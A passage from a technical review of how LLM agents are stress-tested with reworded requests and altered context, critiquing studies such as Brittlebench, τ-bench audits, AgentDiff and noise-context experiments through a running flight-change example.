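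An entailment test uses a classifier to decide whether one text follows from another. Anyone who spends at most 80 dollars also spends at most 800, so the altered limit follows from the original, but the original does not follow from the altered limit. The request without a new date also follows from the full request. A test that checks only whether the edited request follows from the original would accept both edits, while one that requires entailment in both directions should reject them. Because the classifier is given only the texts and not the database, a two-way test would also reject "at most 100 dollars", even though that edit is harmless here.

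Romanou and colleagues define a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. This definition allows any change of style and is close to requiring that the task stay solvable and have the same end state. The second condition is too strict for agents, because an agent can recover a deleted date by asking for it.

The validation focused on the four edits considered riskiest: typing errors, deleted small words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found that five had lost crucial information, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Three expert annotators judged a smaller sample of 35 questions for each combination of edit and test set. They agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94.0%.

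These figures are hard to reconcile, because a judge that rejects 0.2% of questions can disagree with people on 6% only if people reject many questions that it accepts. Unless the annotators' sample was unusual, the preservation rate for these four edits may be closer to 94% than 99.8%. The lower rate would be less surprising, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error.

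The annotators rated the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of ratings were 4 or 5, and exact agreement was 90.2%. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, also graded them, and its grades matched the rounded human average in 83.3% of cases. For every type of edit except paraphrasing, the team also measured the cosine similarity between original and altered questions, which averaged 0.962. This adds little evidence that the questions kept their meaning, since cosine similarity can miss a reversed meaning and an average can hide a few badly damaged questions.

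LLM judges can also be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the policy, transcript and answer key for failed τ-bench runs, and asked whether the benchmark was at fault. Compared with the team's manual review, GPT-5 caught 23 of 25 flawed tasks but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged 9. GPT-5 accepted nearly everything in Brittlebench but was far too strict here, so a judge needs to be checked against human reviewers on the particular question it will answer.

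The tester can also re-run a reference solution, which is a stored sequence of correct actions, in the perturbed environment and confirm that it passes. This detects missing flights and broken success checks, but it can't show that the request is still understandable. If the tester has deleted the date 14 May from the request and the customer's instructions, the stored solution still passes because it already contains the date.

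Such a check would help interpret one Brittlebench result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, edits to words almost eliminated success. Romanou and colleagues explain that models copied the damage into their code, for example by writing "numbe r" instead of "number". But each HumanEval problem supplies the start of a function, and the usual scoring program joins this start to the model's continuation. If the program used the altered start, a space inside a name could break the code whatever the model wrote. Running HumanEval's own solutions after the altered starts would show how much of the drop came from the test.

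### How invalid tasks imitate fragility

Let p be the agent's clean success rate, q the share of perturbed tasks that are impossible, and s the agent's true relative degradation on the rest. If the impossible tasks are spread evenly,

measured success = p(1 − q)(1 − s).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of clean tasks and isn't sensitive to the perturbations, but the perturbations make 10% of the tasks impossible. Its measured success rate would fall to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. That is a relative drop of (80 − 72)/80 = 10%, caused entirely by the impossible tasks in the test.

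If a perturbation makes 10% of tasks impossible, an agent that is otherwise insensitive to it shows a relative degradation of 10%, whatever its clean success rate. In percentage points, an agent with 90% clean success loses nine and one with 50% loses five, so the better agent looks more fragile. These figures assume that the impossible tasks are spread evenly across those the agent normally solves and those it fails. An agent with 80% clean success would stay at 80% if it already failed all the impossible tasks, but would drop to 70%, a relative degradation of 12.5%, if it normally solved them all.

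A tester can estimate q, the fraction of impossible tasks, from a human-reviewed sample and correct for it. If D is the measured relative degradation, the true degradation is s = 1 − (1 − D)/(1 − q). For example, if D is 15% and q is 10%, then s is about 5.6%.

Some of Brittlebench's smaller effects are doubtful for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the clean multiple-choice questions and 4.3 points lower when they contained typing errors. If those errors made 6% of the questions unanswerable and the model guessed among four options, that alone would lower its score by about three points.

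Impossible perturbations have a larger effect on scores that require success on every version. Worst-of-M success is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds under all M sampled perturbations. If each task has five perturbations, each with an independent 10% chance of being impossible, only about 59% of tasks remain possible in all five versions. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and is unaffected by wording would score about 47%.

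### Errors in the original tasks

Many of the clean tasks in τ-bench, unlike those discussed so far, had errors. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task and, according to Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In one, the answer key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

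Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such inconsistencies capped airline scores at about 70%. On their corrected tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last place to first. They also made the customers' instructions more detailed, so some of the gain may come from easier tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 airline tasks before they learned of the earlier audit. Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is good evidence that the problem is real, though careful reviewers disagree about individual cases. Without the 25 flawed tasks, average pass^5 across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. However, the team had looked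 for flaws partly among tasks that agents almost never solved, so some of this rise is due to how they searched. The maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark released corrected task sets in March 2026, as part of τ³-bench.

Whether errors present in both versions of a task cancel out depends on the measure and on the error. Suppose an agent's success on the 26 sound tasks falls from 80% to 60%, and it always fails the other 24. Over all 50 tasks, its success falls from 41.6% to 31.2%. The loss shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 10, but the relative loss stays at 25%. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues, who measure robustness as the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, found that accuracy rose clearly on the 26 sound tasks but robustness did not improve consistently.

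Task errors that agents sometimes get past don't cancel out when scores on the original and perturbed versions are compared. In the task with two credit cards, the original wording might lead an agent to choose the accepted card in nine runs out of ten, and a paraphrase might lead it to choose the other card just as often. Its score would fall from 90% to 10% although both cards fit the request. In the certificate task, a rewording that makes the agent follow the policy more closely turns a pass into a failure. Errors like these can make an agent look more or less fragile than it is, and the tester can't tell which without reading the tasks.

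### The cost of strict filtering

Removing every doubtful perturbation can make an agent look more robust than it is. A strict filter accepts extra spaces and changed capitals but rejects the rambling or oddly phrased requests that real customers send. A language model used as the filter may also have trouble with the same sentences as the agent, and would then remove the tasks the agent would fail. At the error rate Kirgis and colleagues observed, GPT-5 would reject about 43 of 90 sound tasks to catch 9 of 10 broken ones.

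This is a good argument against filtering by resemblance to the original, but it only weakly supports keeping broken tasks. A filter based on end states would keep the fully reworded flight request despite its large edit distance. Testers can also repair a task instead of dropping it, by accepting a second valid outcome or adding a customer who can answer questions. Cuadron and colleagues revised the τ-bench tasks in this way to keep the benchmark's full coverage.

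If doubt remains, the tester can report results with and without the rejected tasks. Suppose an agent with 80% clean success attempts 100 perturbed tasks, of which the filter rejects 20. It succeeds on 64 of the 80 accepted tasks and 8 of the 20 rejected ones, so its score is 80% with the filter and 72% without. The relative degradation is zero if the filter was right about all 20 rejected tasks and 10% if it was wrong about all 20. Human review of those tasks would resolve most of this uncertainty, with far less work than reviewing all 100.

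## Changes to the user's request

Two customers who want the same flight change rarely word their requests the same way. The table gives seven altered versions of the request about booking 7QK2 used as the running example.

| Change | Altered request | Are all the facts explicit? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Chnage booking 7QK2 from 12 May to 14 May, keep teh aisle seat, spend at most 80 dollars." | Yes |
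| Synonyms | "Move reservation 7QK2 from 12 May to 14 May, retain the aisle seat, pay at most 80 dollars." | Yes |
| Reordering | "Spend at most 80 dollars, keep the aisle seat, change booking 7QK2 from 12 May to 14 May." | Yes |
| Added remark | The original, followed by "It's for my sister's wedding." | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Could you put 7QK2 on a 14 May flight? It's on 12 May now. I need to stay on the aisle, and 80 dollars is the most I'll spend." | Yes |
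| Self-correction | "Change booking 7QK2 from 12 May to 15 May, sorry, 14 May, keep the aisle seat, spend at most 80 dollars." | Yes, but the agent must work out which date counts |
| Paraphrase with implied facts | "Move 7QK2 two days later, same kind of seat, spend at most 80 dollars." | No, the agent must look up the date and the seat |

A typing error leaves the facts of a request intact unless it changes the booking reference, a date or the price limit. A paraphrase can state every fact explicitly or leave some for the agent to infer, and the two versions test different skills. An agent that fails on "two days later" may have understood the sentence but miscounted the days. Gupta's formal scale puts paraphrase and self-correction on the same level, so a lower score at that level wouldn't show which of these skills was missing. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) classes these changes as instruction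 noise, separate from tool-execution noise.

### Rewording compared with faults and interface changes

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, compared the effect of rewording with the effects of two other disturbances. They used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that passed the audit by Cuadron and colleagues, and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent browses the web, runs code and reads files to find a short factual answer. Their protocol runs each unchanged task five times, with the model's randomness set to its minimum where the provider allows it.

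GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a second condition, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. The third condition changed the interface, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or by switching from 24-hour to 12-hour times. The score for each condition is

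R = min(success under the change / success on unchanged tasks, 1).

A value of 0.9 means that the agent lost a tenth of its successes, and the cap at 1 hides any improvement.

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for faults and for interface changes. The ratio for rewording varied much more between models and improved modestly in the newest ones. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since the models handled real technical failures but had trouble with reworded requests.

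The fault injection method makes the contrast less surprising. In the code printed in the paper, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent receives an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the experiments ran that code, a fault reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would then encounter no faults in about 81% of its tasks, whereas the rewording affects every task.

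On GAIA, the interface condition also edits the question. The printed example removes the question's capital letters, adds "please" and "thank you", and writes out the date in words. Most models' scores dropped only slightly under such edits, so a change to the request's text can't by itself explain the larger drops under the hurried-user rewordings.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results website, has a page for each agent. The figures in the next table come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku. The Claude 3.5 Haiku figures are from an older version of the site.

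| Agent | Clean success | Faults | Interface changes | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.5 lost none of its successes when requests were reworded but about 8% when the interface changed, the opposite of the general finding. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect score for rewording but completes only a fifth of the tasks, so the ratio doesn't show whether an agent performs the tasks well.

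These numbers come from few runs. The clean success rates of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku equal 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. None of the three rates matches a whole number of successes out of 130, the total for five runs of each task. GPT-5.2's ratios fit 41 successes under rewording and 42 under interface changes, a difference of one run. Its loss of six successes under rewording could come from just two tasks that failed in all three runs.

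The effect looks larger on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists a clean success rate of 68.5% for the top-ranked agent. The ratio of its success rate under each change to its clean rate is 0.99 for faults and 0.98 for interface changes, and the average over those two conditions and rewording is 0.91. The ratio for rewording must then be about 0.76, or a drop in success from 68.5% to roughly 52%.

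Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference between the benchmarks comes from how much freedom each gives the agent. In τ-bench a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, while in GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search. That seems plausible, but there is also a simpler explanation. In τ-bench the rewording goes into the instructions for the simulated customer. The customer's messages already vary in the clean runs, so the experiment compares one set of varied wordings with another.

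It is also unclear whether the rewordings always kept the original meaning. The published protocol filters out formatting debris and texts of fewer than ten characters, but describes no check on meaning. One printed GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording is "whats the population of paris", which solves two of the three steps for the agent. In an example from a stronger setting, which the main results don't use, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", three in total, so an agent could reasonably book the wrong number of checked bags.

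GAIA may be especially exposed to such slips because it accepts only answers that match the reference almost exactly. If a casual rewording drops an instruction about the answer's format, a correct answer could be marked wrong. Without human review of the rewordings, we can't tell how much of the drop to 52% is due to the agent.

### Wording compared with layout

The hurried-user style mixes typing errors, abbreviations and paraphrase, so we can't tell from its ratio which of them hurts performance. Zhang and Guo (2026) applied five kinds of change separately in *AgentDiff*. Paraphrase and synonym substitution alter the words that carry the meaning, while reordering, reformatting and inserting an irrelevant sentence alter the presentation. None of the five should change the correct answer.

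The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA). Ten models attempted them in two scaffolds, plain step-by-step reasoning and ReAct. Each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold is a cell. Eight extra cells, added to compare programs that generate the rewordings, bring the total to 68, with 1,530 runs on original questions and about 11,150 on altered ones. (One variant of each kind per question would give at most 7,650, so the second total doesn't fit the procedure as described.)

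Their measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of altered questions on which the agent's final answer differs from its own answer to the original. A switch from a wrong answer to the right one counts just as much as the opposite. For each cell,

Δ = average rate for paraphrase and synonyms − average rate for reordering, formatting and distractors.

Paraphrases change more text than reformatting does, so the comparison needs to account for the size of the change. Within each cell, Zhang and Guo sorted the variants into ten bins by edit distance and took equal numbers of both classes from each bin. After matching, the average gap was 19.69 percentage points, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Matching on word overlap, embedding distance or change in length gave average gaps of 18.9 to 20.9 points. Chance differences between runs can't easily explain a gap this large, because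 they raise the inconsistency rate for both classes.

Several of the study's other checks had poor results. An earlier version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, lists them in its abstract, while the later version reports most of them in an appendix.

The most basic problem is that the 68 cells are not independent, since cells that share a model tend to behave alike. A cluster bootstrap allows for this by repeatedly redrawing whole groups of related results, such as all the cells of one model, and recalculating the estimate each time. According to the earlier abstract, one estimate lost statistical significance under the stricter version of this test, but the abstract doesn't specify which. In the later version of the paper, a regression that clusters cells by model shows no significant effect of accuracy, scaffold or type of task on the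 gap.

The average gap also depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them it is 11.10 points over 48 cells, which implies about 40 points for the 20 Qwen cells. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a larger one checked them, whereas fixed rules produced and checked the changes in presentation. If the small model sometimes changed a question's meaning and the checker missed it, only the paraphrase results would be affected. Such errors could therefore explain the direction of the gap and part of its size.

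A second judge, from another model family, reassessed 1,486 decisions. Its agreement with the first, by Cohen's kappa, was

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.50.

If chance would make the judges agree half of the time, this value means that they agreed in 75% of cases. With the second judge's decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells, which is close to what chance would produce. Individual cells are noisy because each had only about 41 of these decisions, but a 20-point gap should have been positive in more of them.

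Changing the model that writes the rewordings also changed which cells looked fragile. Across eight cells, the gaps found with rewordings from two Qwen models had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation between the smaller Qwen model and MiMo-v2.5-Pro was 0.34, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few cells.

Zhang and Guo kept Qwen2.5-14B out of the main analysis to test a prediction. They expected a clear gap for capable models on manageable tasks, and little or none for weak models or on competition mathematics.

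| Cells | Capable model, manageable task | Weak model or competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 28 original cells | +13.0 points | −1.6 points |
| 6 cells with the new model | +1.08 points | +0.38 points |
| Both together | +10.0 points | −1.4 points |

The paper presents the combined row (p ≈ 0.001) as confirmation, but nearly all of the difference comes from the original cells. The new model's gaps were in the predicted direction in three of four cells and averaged about one point. The table also conflicts with the headline result. Only 14 of its 28 original cells had a positive gap, whereas the headline count implies that at most four of the 68 cells lacked one, so the two analyses can't be based on the same measurements.

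Wording probably matters more than layout for many models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support. Synonyms consistently lowered language models' scores, while changes in sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes raised them. But 20 points is a poor estimate for a current agent, because seven of Zhang and Guo's ten models have nine billion parameters or fewer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that most tests of reworded problems used older or smaller models, and that scores fell less for the few newer models tested.

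### Whether larger models are steadier

If newer models handle rewording better, their size might be the reason, but the evidence is thin and mixed. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 19 problems in mathematics, science and economics. Each problem appeared in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, shortened, framed as an academic exercise, framed as a business case, and with an added contrast to another scenario. The paper treats the contrast as a control because it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. Although the title refers to agents, the models had no tools. They answered each version once.

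The study scores each response by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference solution, and does not check whether the answer is right. A response counts as stable if its score moves by less than 0.05 when the problem changes. Embeddings capture numbers poorly, so a response with a wrong final figure could count as stable. A correct solution could also count as unstable because it is worded differently.

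| Model pair | Stable responses, smaller model | Stable responses, larger model | Average change in score, smaller model | Average change in score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4, 70B and 405B | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

The paper's results show no consistent advantage for larger models, but they don't support its stronger conclusion that larger models are more fragile. The larger model has more stable responses in two of the three pairs of models, and the smaller model has the lower average change in two. For gpt-oss, the larger model is more stable on both measures, although the text suggests the opposite.

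Nineteen problems are too few to settle such comparisons. The stability percentages are consistent with counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight versions, including the unchanged one. The two Qwen models differ by 15 responses, equivalent to about two problems. The standard error of Qwen3-30B's 79.6% would be about 3 percentage points if all the responses were independent, but closer to 9 if the versions of a problem succeed or fail together. Each response also came from a single run with considerable randomness, so a change in score reflects both the new wording and run-to-run variation.

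A sample of 19 problems can still reveal a large effect. When the contrast was added, average similarity scores fell for all seven models, and gpt-oss-120b's fell by 0.449. But an answer that discusses the contrast will resemble the reference solution less even if it solves the problem correctly. The academic and business framings made almost no difference for most models. The problems cover eight subjects, with only two or three problems each, which is too few to draw conclusions about any one subject.

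More tests would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't fix a doubtful measure. In a far larger study, Terragni reports violation rates of up to 80% for individual metamorphic relations, but warns that the similarity score used to compare two outputs effectively becomes part of the test.

Other studies disagree about the effect of model size. Kostić and colleagues found that robustness did not rise consistently with size and depended strongly on the task. Rabanser and colleagues report that larger models are generally more robust, but that smaller models are often at least as consistent when they repeat the same task. Their robustness score averages faults, interface changes and rewording, so it doesn't measure robustness to rewording alone. An airline choosing between two models would learn more from running both on its own customers' requests than from comparing their sizes.

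### Why a rewording changes a long run

Zhang and Guo used transcripts from 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B to measure where an agent's reasoning diverges after a question is altered. They compared the agent's written reasoning on each altered question with its reasoning on the original, step by step. Changes of wording and changes of presentation had similar effects at the first step. At the second step, the reasoning was about 6 percentage points less similar to the original after a change of wording than after a change of presentation, and at the third and fourth steps the gap was about 9 points. The agent usually began with the same action, so checking only the first action would usually miss the difference.

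This drift rarely affected the outcome. In the same model, changes of wording altered the final answer only about one percentage point more often than changes of presentation did. Some of the drift may be a change in vocabulary, since an agent that reads "reservation" will tend to write it in its reasoning, although that should already show at the first step. Across the main set of models, changes of wording affected 0.38 more steps after the point of divergence than changes of presentation did on GSM8K, but there was no clear difference on MATH or HotpotQA. The earlier version of the paper retracts two previous explanations that failed to replicate, which is a reason to treat this one as tentative.

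Explanations for why the reasoning drifts are still conjecture. In the flight example, the agent might misread the new sentence and take "80 dollars is the most I'll spend" as a limit on the whole fare instead of the extra charge. It might also understand the request but copy its wording into a search, and get different results because the search tool matches words. A casual tone could lead the model to answer briefly and skip a check it would have made after a formal request. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on GAIA, an early difference in reading leads the agent to search differently, but this is also conjecture because they infer it from the difference in scores between the two benchmarks.

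A tester can separate some of these possibilities. If the agent searches for flights on 14 May with an 80-dollar limit on the extra charge in both runs, it has read those two facts correctly, and a later failure has another cause. The tester can also restore the original request at that point and let the agent continue. If it still fails as often, the new wording is no longer causing the failures.

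Such comparisons need several runs of both the clean and the reworded request. Xu and colleagues audited 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the clean task and failed the perturbed one. This is a sensible way to find candidate causes, but it also picks up tasks that the agent sometimes fails regardless of wording. If two clean runs of the same request differ by the third step, a difference at that step after a rewording is no evidence that the wording caused it.

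## Changes to the surrounding context

An agent reads much more than the request, so it can fail even when the request has not been reworded. A context stress test keeps the request word for word and adds, removes or corrupts the material around it. In the flight example, the sentence about booking 7QK2 stays the same while the chat history, the airline's policy or the agent's saved notes change.

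| Kind of change | Example | What the tester can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | A chat about airport parking comes before the request | Tokens added, and their position |
| Greater length | The policy gives worked examples of every date-change rule | Total tokens, or the ratio of new to old length |
| Outdated or false statements | A saved note gives the date of 7QK2 as 11 May | Number or share of false items |
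| Missing history | The message in which the customer chose a credit card is gone | Number of facts removed, or tokens kept |
| Conflicting instructions | An old policy page forbids date changes by chat and the current page permits them | Number of conflicts, their position and how forceful they are |

Irrelevant material also makes the context longer, so a tester who wants to separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length needs to compare contexts of equal length. For instance, one condition could add 2,000 tokens about another customer's booking, and a second could add 2,000 tokens from a city guide.

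The last three kinds can easily make a task invalid. An agent that reads the wrong date in a saved note can still find the right one by looking up the booking. But if two undated policy pages disagree, the agent has no way to tell which is current, and the end-state check only measures whether it made the same choice as the tester.

### Length, memory and missing history

Long agent runs usually have more steps as well as more text, and every step is another chance to fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effects of steps and text with nine models and synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. The models received the operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the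 full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with the single message.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But the shortened history removed information along with tokens, so the result mainly shows that models need a record of their earlier work. None of the three conditions added irrelevant filler. *AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that length alone did not explain failures in long episodes. At the same total length, models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs.

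When testing with outdated statements, a tester can set the share of stored facts to corrupt. In one experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a corruption rate of 0.3 caused a harm of 0.25 in one memory system, the only effect that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. A system that extracted facts with fixed patterns had a harm of at most 0.05 because its patterns rejected the corrupted records. A version that used a language model to extract facts accepted them, and its harm rose to 0.20. The same corruption rate can therefore expose two agents to very different numbers of false statements.

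An agent may also look robust to false memories because it hardly uses memory, as GPT-3.5 did with the airline policy. In the same study, one agent had the correct, most recent value available in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) considers the case closest to the flight example, in which an agent books a customer's "usual airline" from memory although the current context already shows that the customer has switched. Some outdated facts are harder to spot because nobody has contradicted them directly. If a customer mentions moving from Madrid to Oslo, a note that lists Madrid as the home airport is probably out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios and contexts of up to 150,000 tokens, and found that models struggled to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories.

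Agents often lose history through compaction, in which the scaffold replaces a long conversation with a shorter version before it reaches the model's token limit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines the trigger as a fraction α of that limit, so with a limit of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 160,000 tokens. The study tests whether side constraints, such as a customer's earlier instruction never to book overnight flights, survive compaction. A tester can delete one such fact by hand, which precisely bounds the change, or run the real compaction program, which shows what the agent would lose in practice.

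### Meaningless text before single questions

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) studied irrelevant material that had no meaning. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", excluding strings common in English. From these they built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Random letters break into many short tokens, so each context has only about 21,000 characters. The model received the context as a separate message before the question.

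The sample had 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA tests short facts. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten contexts. Six models ran without reasoning. Reasoning cannot be turned off in the other two, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

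For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The two measures are

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions,

worst-tail loss = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ).

Suppose the added text raises success on one of a test's ten questions from 20% to 80%, lowers success on another from 90% to 30%, and doesn't affect the rest. Average accuracy is unchanged, but instability is (60 + 60)/10 = 12 percentage points and the worst-tail loss is 60 percentage points.

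GPT-5.5's accuracy changed little on average, by between −0.9 and +0.6 points across the four sets, while its instability ranged from 1.4% to 4.9% and its worst-tail loss from 4.3% to 12.2%. The highest instability and worst-tail loss both came from other models on GPQA.

| Model on GPQA | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
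| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, since chance raises scores on some questions and lowers them on others. The published values are therefore net of a noise floor estimated from the clean runs. This correction is large, lowering GPT-5.5's instability on GPQA from 9.5% to 4.9%.

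To check the worst-tail loss, Zhang and colleagues also picked the worst questions using half of the trials and measured the loss on the other half, so that the same unlucky trials could not affect both steps. This gave a higher loss than the subtraction method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the loss was 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 40.0% to 74.8%. The interval is wide because a tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, but chance can't explain a loss of this size.

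High instability isn't always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability in the study, but its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Its instability before the noise correction was 16.4%, made up of about 12.5 points of gains and 4 points of losses. The claim that gains and losses cancel out fits GPT-5.5 much better than this model.

The formula can also miss context sensitivity because it averages over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value. A question that always succeeds after five contexts and always fails after the other five counts as stable if its clean success rate is 50%. With only two trials per context, the experiment couldn't have measured such differences well anyway.

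Some of the errors are in simple arithmetic. In a clean run, GPT-5.4 without reasoning first chose 19 for 22/2 + 9, then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20. After the meaningless text, it kept 19. A language model classified GPT-5.4's errors on MMLU-Pro and attributed 61.6% of the new ones to calculation.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Two halves of the same model's trials had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference between models. A list of fragile questions found with one model therefore can't be reused for another.

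### Text type, length and reasoning effort

Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4. The question-and-answer history had the largest effect, perhaps because it looked most like the task. Of the four types of context, it is also the most similar to an agent's chat history, which gives some reason to expect the effect outside artificial text.

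Even ten tokens of random letters caused measurable instability. Longer contexts generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail loss stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A severity scale based on length therefore can't assume that a task that fails at one level also fails at all higher levels, and a short-context test may not reveal which tasks will fail in a long conversation.

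Reasoning before answering removed much of the instability and worst-tail loss. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both, although raising it from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail loss. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, but prompting it to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail loss from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, the same prompt lowered worst-tail loss only from 11.8% to 7.6%, perhaps because extra thinking helps less when the model has to recall a fact.

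Later stages of training sometimes made models less stable. The base version of Gemma 4 12B had a worst-tail loss of 24.5% on the older MMLU exam, compared with 40.7% for the version trained to follow instructions. The corresponding losses for Qwen3.5-9B were 13.7% and 21.3%. Both comparisons used 1,000-token contexts and read the probability of the correct option directly, so they needed no noise correction.

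All these results come from single questions, answered in one response without tools. An agent reads the irrelevant text again at every step, which gives it more chances to go wrong, but it can also recover when a tool returns an error, so the effect on its success could be larger or smaller. Most of the headline figures come from models without reasoning. Many agents use reasoning, so these figures may overstate the risk for those agents.

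The need to compare each task with itself applies more directly to agents. If an agent completes as many flight changes as before but fails different ones, its average success rate stays the same. Measuring that change by repeating this design on the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench would take 26 × 40 = 1,040 runs per agent, and the worst tenth would contain only three tasks.

An average is more informative when clean success is close to 100%, because gains can offset only small losses. If an agent succeeds in 98% of both clean and perturbed runs, gains can add at most two points to its average over all tasks, so losses can subtract at most two points. One task in fifty could still go from always succeeding to always failing.

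### Twelve kinds of change in long agent tasks

Xu and colleagues tested full agent runs. They combined the four perturbation targets with three types of change: removing needed information, adding irrelevant information and introducing errors. The table shows their editing rules applied to the flight example.

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No price limit | 300 words about the trip | "aisel seat" |
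| Procedures | No step for confirming the change | A tutorial on lost baggage | The wrong name for the booking tool |
| Carried-over context | No mention of the chosen card | A settled chat about parking | The customer's name misspelled |
| Tools | No flight search | Three near-duplicate search tools | A required field renamed |

To construct a perturbation, a language model picks a target and a perturbation type that suit the task. A model then writes the edit from worked examples, under rules that protect the answer and forbid words such as "fake" or "trap". If the edit removes information, the scoring is changed to require the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it. A separate model checks that only one target has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to success remains and the task still runs. An edit that fails any check is regenerated.

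These rules set clearer limits on what an edit may touch than on how large it may be. To make a request redundant, for example, the model may repeat the main requirement two or three times, digress about unrelated work, or add at least 300 words of backstory, with no stated maximum. For an 18-word request like the flight change, 300 words is more than 16 times the original length. The rules for incorrect context mostly allow misspellings and changed capitals, but one published example sends the agent to the wrong source document, a much more serious error.

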